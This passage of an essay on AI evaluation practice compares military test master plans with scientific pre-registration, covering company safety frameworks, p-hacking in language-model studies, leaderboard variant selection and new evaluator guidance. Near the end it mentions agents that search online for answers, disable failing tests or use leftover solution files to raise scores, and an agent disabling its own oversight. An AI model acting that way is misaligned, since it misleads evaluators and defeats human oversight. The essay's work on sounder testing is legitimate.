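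OpenAI also changed its criteria in 2025, when it stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous ability, arguing that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. The framework's first version had set its most serious persuasion threshold at content that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief, which sounds like it could cause severe harm.

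### Early thresholds and weak promises

There are good reasons to let companies revise their thresholds. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. The company later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. By October 2024, it no longer thought that this ability, at the level it had specified, required those safeguards. Keeping the threshold would have meant spending effort on the wrong danger. The Navy's formal requirements for the P-8A patrol aircraft were similarly misdirected, because they left out its ability to find submarines.

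Anthropic dropped its prespecified evaluations at the same time. It argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or give warnings too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Instead, it required evidence that a model was well below the threshold.

However, the same 2024 review shows how easily a company can excuse itself for breaking its own rules. Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late, then extended the interval from three months to six so that evaluators would not have to rush. It also replaced some of the tests named in its policy without amending the policy, and did not design the tests in one area to provide the safety margin it had promised. The company judged that these lapses had created no more than minimal risk and concluded, among other lessons, that its policies needed more flexibility. Each explanation is plausible,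 but every one of these rules became looser after Anthropic had failed to follow it, and nobody outside the company had to agree to the changes.

Flexibility is much easier to justify in a policy that has to last for years than in the tests of a single model, which need to stay fixed only for the few weeks that testing takes. Anthropic could leave its broad definition of CB-2 open to revision and still write down, before evaluators start testing the next model, which exercises they will run, how many people will take part and what score would count as crossing the threshold. The board wouldn't need to approve these details. Giving a dated copy to an outside reviewer would be enough to show whether anyone changed them.

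By February 2026 the lack of such criteria was causing difficulty inside Anthropic too. The company noted that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 even though it had decided the model was below the threshold. This was a sensible response to an unclear result, and similar to OpenAI's treatment of Astra.

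### Legal duties and outside testing

Company frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. GovAI notes that laws in California and New York and the EU AI Act have built on them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices match California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI still bases its definition of serious risks on its *Preparedness Framework*, so its own thresholds shape what it presents to regulators. Anthropic also uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its policy.

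Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and the overall pace of progress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his reason for wanting outside control: "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

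Government agencies, or organisations they license, would have to test the most advanced models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and could stop the company from training it further or using it internally. This would be more power than DOT&E has over weapons. It would also take some decisions away from Amodei, who shares the final say on risk reports under Anthropic's current policy.

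Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which Anthropic has begun to do voluntarily. Evaluators with that access could see which tests a company planned, which ones it ran and which results it left out. Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may do research aimed at improving future models, but a company can easily drop a voluntary step like this.

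*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei sees federal rules as a minimum that states could exceed, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

Much would depend on how the law defined an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants a clear administrative process so that officials can't block a model through arbitrary or secret decisions. Officials would therefore need to tell companies before testing what evidence would lead to a block. The choice of testers would matter too, because a licensed organisation that relied on AI companies for its income would have a reason to be lenient. Anthropic already recognises this problem in its rules for outside reviewers, and lawmakers could apply the same rules to anyone they license.

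## Does committing in advance give better results than ad hoc testing?

No controlled comparison of AI programmes with and without master plans seems to exist. Such a comparison would be hard to arrange because the Pentagon requires the plan, and programmes without one tend to be small or urgent, which could explain any difference in how well their systems worked. The evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from medicine, psychology and a few recent AI studies, and concerns pre-registration, the closest scientific equivalent of a master plan.

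Most of these studies count how often researchers report success. A fall in that number is an improvement only if the successes no longer reported were false, since a rule that rejected every system would also lower it. For the vehicle-finding model, committing in advance should stop bad models from passing and should not cause more good ones to fail.

### Heart trials and psychology experiments

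*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later (8 per cent). ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public register of trials, opened in 2000, and researchers who used it had to name their main outcome in advance.

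The drop fits the suspicion that earlier researchers had picked whichever outcome looked best. Kaplan and Irvin also ruled out two other explanations, because the share of trials using a placebo had not changed and industry funding did not predict the result. But patients in later trials were often already taking effective drugs, which left a new treatment less room to help. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of those drugs from the effect of registration.

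In psychology, *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary articles with registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44 per cent of 71 registered reports and 96 per cent of 152 ordinary articles.

The two groups differed in more than their format. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier experiments, and researchers may choose to repeat experiments they doubt. Journals also reject ordinary papers with null results, so the gap reflects unpublished studies as well as flexible analysis. Still, 96 per cent is too high to believe, because even if every hypothesis had been true and every study had 80 per cent power, only about 80 per cent would have found support. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes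 a large 2015 project that repeated published psychology experiments. Of the original studies, 97 per cent had reported significant results, but only 36 per cent of the repeats did.

### How far an AI result can move

AI testers have even more room to choose than psychologists, because another run takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro demonstrated this with a simulated study of anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a number one has just seen. The simulation covered 2,430 versions of the same experiment that differed in details such as the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers. Some versions showed strong human-like anchoring, some showed none, and others showed the reverse. A researcher could even leave out the combinations that disagreed and report the same result from three companies' models, which would look like a careful check.

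Horton and colleagues, economists whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that pre-registration has much benefit when anyone can rerun an experiment for a dollar. Rerunning is useful for checking that the published version gives the published result, but it doesn't show how many other versions the researcher tried first.

A prominent case involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the leaderboard before it released Llama 4. Companies could choose which variant's score to make public. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor of Meta, and the leaderboard's operators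 disputed parts of the analysis. The basic problem doesn't depend on those details, because readers who see only the published score can't correct for the hidden ones.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) presents a short pre-registration template and a qualitative study of it with machine-learning researchers. Such a study can show whether people find the template workable, but not whether it makes their results more reliable.

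### Registering a test for the next model

In June 2026, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, of Johns Hopkins and Carnegie Mellon universities, published a better test of the effect in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. They wanted to fix a weakness of ordinary pre-registration, in which a researcher can try out an existing language model in private and then register whatever worked. They proposed registering the experiment and then running it on the next suitable model that a company releases, because nobody can tune a prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet.

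The researchers built two tasks in which any positive finding had to be false. In one, models judged whether 100 scientific reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, were written by AI. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days, neither lower in calories on average, and said on which day the person ate fewer calories. The researchers ran 11 configurations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a "hack" whenever a configuration labelled at least 3 per cent of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53 per cent of the time. Then they checked whether the same configuration also worked on the next model.

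| Task | Hacks | Failed to carry over | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58.2% to 83.7% |

They also followed their own advice by registering the procedure on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released Grok 4.20, the first eligible model. Seven configurations had hacked the previous model, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20.

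The 73 per cent needs careful reading, because the 53 per cent threshold is low. With 100 diaries, a model that guessed at random would reach it about 31 per cent of the time, and statistical significance would have required 59 per cent. Across all the models, only 44 of 184 usable diary results reached the threshold, so about 76 per cent fell short regardless of the previous model's result. A hack on one model therefore predicted almost nothing about the next, and many of these hacks were probably luck.

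That doesn't count against the method, since removing lucky results is the main purpose of a fresh test. But the figure isn't the share of deliberate manipulations the method would defeat. A lasting bias can survive a fresh test. When models judged ten reviews at a time, three in a row produced enough false alarms to count as hacks, at 3, 3 and 13 per cent. If a master plan uses a misleading measure, a fresh test will likewise repeat the error.

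Thomas and colleagues also checked whether their method would miss true effects, which the heart and psychology studies could not do. They altered the mix of diaries so that the second day really was lower more often. They confirmed these effects on the next model about as often as in a second run on the same model. The method requires waiting for the next release, but that wait would have averaged 14.5 days in the period they studied, which a programme could accept.

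### How rarely evaluators do it

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that gathers what developers and evaluators have published about 635 benchmarks and more than 5,800 models. The tool's pre-registration field was empty for every benchmark, according to *PRML*, a Manifund funding appeal from the developer of a tool for time-stamping test criteria.

An empty field means that a reader of the published results had no plan to check them against. It doesn't prove that nobody had a plan, because Reuel and colleagues fill the fields from published documents and leave commitments made before a run mainly to separate registers. Other gaps they found make the results even harder to check. Only one organisation had reported a result for 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs. Where several had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's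 5 per cent limit in about half the cases.

The developer behind the funding appeal also read 29 case studies from a Singapore government programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. A reader could work out the decision rule in only three, and only one gave an explicit number. The developer has a product to promote but has published the findings for each case study, so others can check the count. One assurance firm objected that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. If many firms do the same in private, the practice is more common than public documents suggest.

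### What the new guidance asks evaluators to fix

Three documents from 2026 recommend that evaluators decide more before testing. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, provides a step-by-step protocol aimed especially at small and medium-sized teams. In January, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft voluntary guidelines for automated benchmark tests of language models, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed *Best Practice*, its first guidance for outside evaluators.

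| Guidance | What evaluators settle first | What lets others check |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Goals, test methods, analysis and a project plan | A time-stamped registration and a record of deviations |
| NIST draft | What they are measuring, how they will use the results, and which benchmarks suit that purpose | Shared details of the evaluation and its data |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | The purpose, a precise definition of the ability, and the test procedure | Full logs and a record of every setting tried |

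The *PREP-Eval v1.0* protocol is closest to a master plan. Evaluators using it justify their method, specify the analysis, and draft a project plan with a timeline and required resources. They circulate the plan for comment before registering it, and may change it later as long as they document the changes.

The NIST draft starts with objectives. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that evaluators following the draft should record whether each benchmark measures the ability directly or is only a proxy for it. According to the Manifund appeal, the draft also compares fixing criteria in advance to scientific pre-registration.

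The international document gives the most practical advice on keeping exploration out of the final result, which is to divide the test items into three separate sets. Evaluators use a handful of items to see how the model behaves, 70 to 80 per cent to adjust prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the result they report. These shares are a rule of thumb, because they leave few items for the final result when a benchmark is small. With 200 questions, the final set would have 40 to 60, far fewer than the vehicle detector's 128 clips. If evaluators reserved a quarter of the items for the final set, they would need 512 in total to reach 128.

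The document's glossary calls pre-registration best practice. It says evaluators should write and approve draft reports of the results before they start work on the model, which is more than most scientists do. Someone who has to write "the model failed because" in advance will quickly notice if nobody has defined failure. But the guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it doesn't tell evaluators how to choose a pass mark or what should happen if a model misses it.

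The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from France's evaluation institute for evaluators with little time or money. They should first establish who will use the result, for which decision, and what result would change the next step. If no result would change it, they can skip the evaluation and save the money.

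### What it costs to commit

Planning tests in advance takes time, and documenting changes to the plan takes more. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a registered audit of how AI rankings shift with the evaluation method, logged 147 amendments, each with a record of how the team had verified it. The team also halted four defective launches and reported every negative result. This record-keeping is admirable, but a reader who wants to know how closely the final audit follows the original plan has to consider 147 entries. The audit helps by disclosing amendments that affect a hypothesis where they are relevant.

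A plan can also commit testers to something they later find is wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a benchmark for customer-service agents whose answer key contained errors. An agent that confidently gave a right answer could lose marks and look overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, nearly every agent predicted its own success more accurately. A team that had registered the original key should correct it for every model and report both scores, preferably after someone who hasn't seen the scores has checked the answers.

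Even the developer of the time-stamping tool has moved a deadline, from 1 December 2026 to 1 February 2027. The developer had promised to stop seeking money for the project if it failed a test of outside adoption by the original date. More kinds of evidence now count as success, too. The funding page carries a correction that gives the old date and criterion, so readers can judge whether the change was reasonable.

 

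Commitment can also give false assurance. An official who sees a dated plan may assume its criteria were good, when the date shows only that they were set before the result. The tool's developer claims no more than that. Formal thresholds gave similar false assurance about the P-8A patrol aircraft. Corporate Compliance Insights makes a similar point about a NIST draft that discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being good once it becomes a target.

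People can also register a plan dishonestly. A team could try 20 prompts in private, register the one that worked and call the next run a confirmation. Vaccaro's template calls for researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. This is a weaker protection than withheld data. Researchers could lie, although they would have to keep the lie consistent with their logs.

### Using exploration to plan the next test

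The most serious objection to committing in advance is that testers often learn most from things they did not plan to look for. The international guidance tells evaluators to read transcripts of individual runs, where they may find that a model searched for the answers online, disabled a failing test or came across a leftover solution file, any of which can raise the score.

Pre-registration allows this kind of probing but requires people to label the findings as exploratory. The label matters more for some findings than for others. If a tester catches an agent disabling its own oversight, one confirmed case proves that it can happen, even without a registered hypothesis, and the programme should act on it at once. But if the tester wants to say how often it happens, or that a repair has stopped it, they need new cases, separate from the ones that prompted the question.

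For the vehicle detector, the sequence might run as follows:

1. In March, testers spend two days trying to defeat the model and notice that it misses trucks parked against buildings. These cases stay out of the recall figure.
2. In April, the programme adds a measure for such trucks, with a threshold of 0.80 and an objective of 0.90, and budgets for 59 independent vehicles.
3. Developers retrain the model while a separate crew films new trucks in another town.
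4. In May, testers run the retrained model once on the new footage and apply the April threshold.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of how one-off audits miss damage done by AI agents, likewise used separate models for design and confirmation. The researchers designed and tuned their test on four models, then froze the tasks, software and criteria before using any of three others. They also named a substitute in case one of the test's instruments proved invalid. A review of the first version of their plan had found five choices still open, including when to carry out extra runs, and the second version settled them. The researchers later tested two Claude models under the same criteria. Because the plan had labelled such runs exploratory, they reported the results in full but left them out of the totals that confirmed their hypotheses.

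Testers can also decide in advance how the results of a pilot will change the main test. In Vaccaro's example, researchers commit to giving a model more context if it answers fewer than 20 per cent of the pilot questions correctly, and to switching to harder questions from a reserve set if it answers more than 90 per cent correctly. They can then adapt the design to the data without inventing a change to suit the result. A master plan could similarly set aside part of its test budget in advance, for example a tenth of the flights for unscripted probing and another tenth for following up what the testers find.

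### What a master plan adds

A pre-registration for the vehicle detector could specify the same 128 clips and limit of eight misses as a master plan, but it would not fund the 71 hours of drone video. Evaluators following *PREP-Eval v1.0* list the resources they need, but they can still run out of money. A master plan's approver has to accept the funding too, which makes it harder for a team to promise 128 clips and quietly test on 40.

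The second difference is outside approval. A public register will accept a weak plan, whereas DOT&E can reject one for a major weapon. Registered reports have a similar check, since reviewers can demand a better design before the journal agrees to publish. Scheel and colleagues' comparison is therefore more relevant to master plans than studies of simple registration, although it can't show how much of the difference it found came from the reviewers.

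The master plan's main practical advantage is its link to a production or fielding decision, because soldiers' safety depends on what officials do with the test result. But that link also weakens the comparison with pre-registration in research. A journal that accepts a registered report will publish it whatever the result, so the researcher no longer needs a positive finding. A defence programme still needs one, because it could lose its funding. Evidence that pre-registration works among researchers with little at stake may therefore overstate how well it would work for such a programme.

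GAO's broadly favourable 1997 review of DOT&E's oversight is still the closest to direct evidence, but it had no comparison group. The Army frequently tested its IVAS goggles without a pass mark, but that is only one case.

The Pentagon could learn more from its own records. Researchers with access to successive versions of master plans could identify programmes that lowered a threshold after a poor test and check how those systems performed in the field. They would need to compare these systems with others that tested similarly poorly but whose thresholds stayed the same, because programmes in trouble are more likely both to lower a threshold and to field a bad system.
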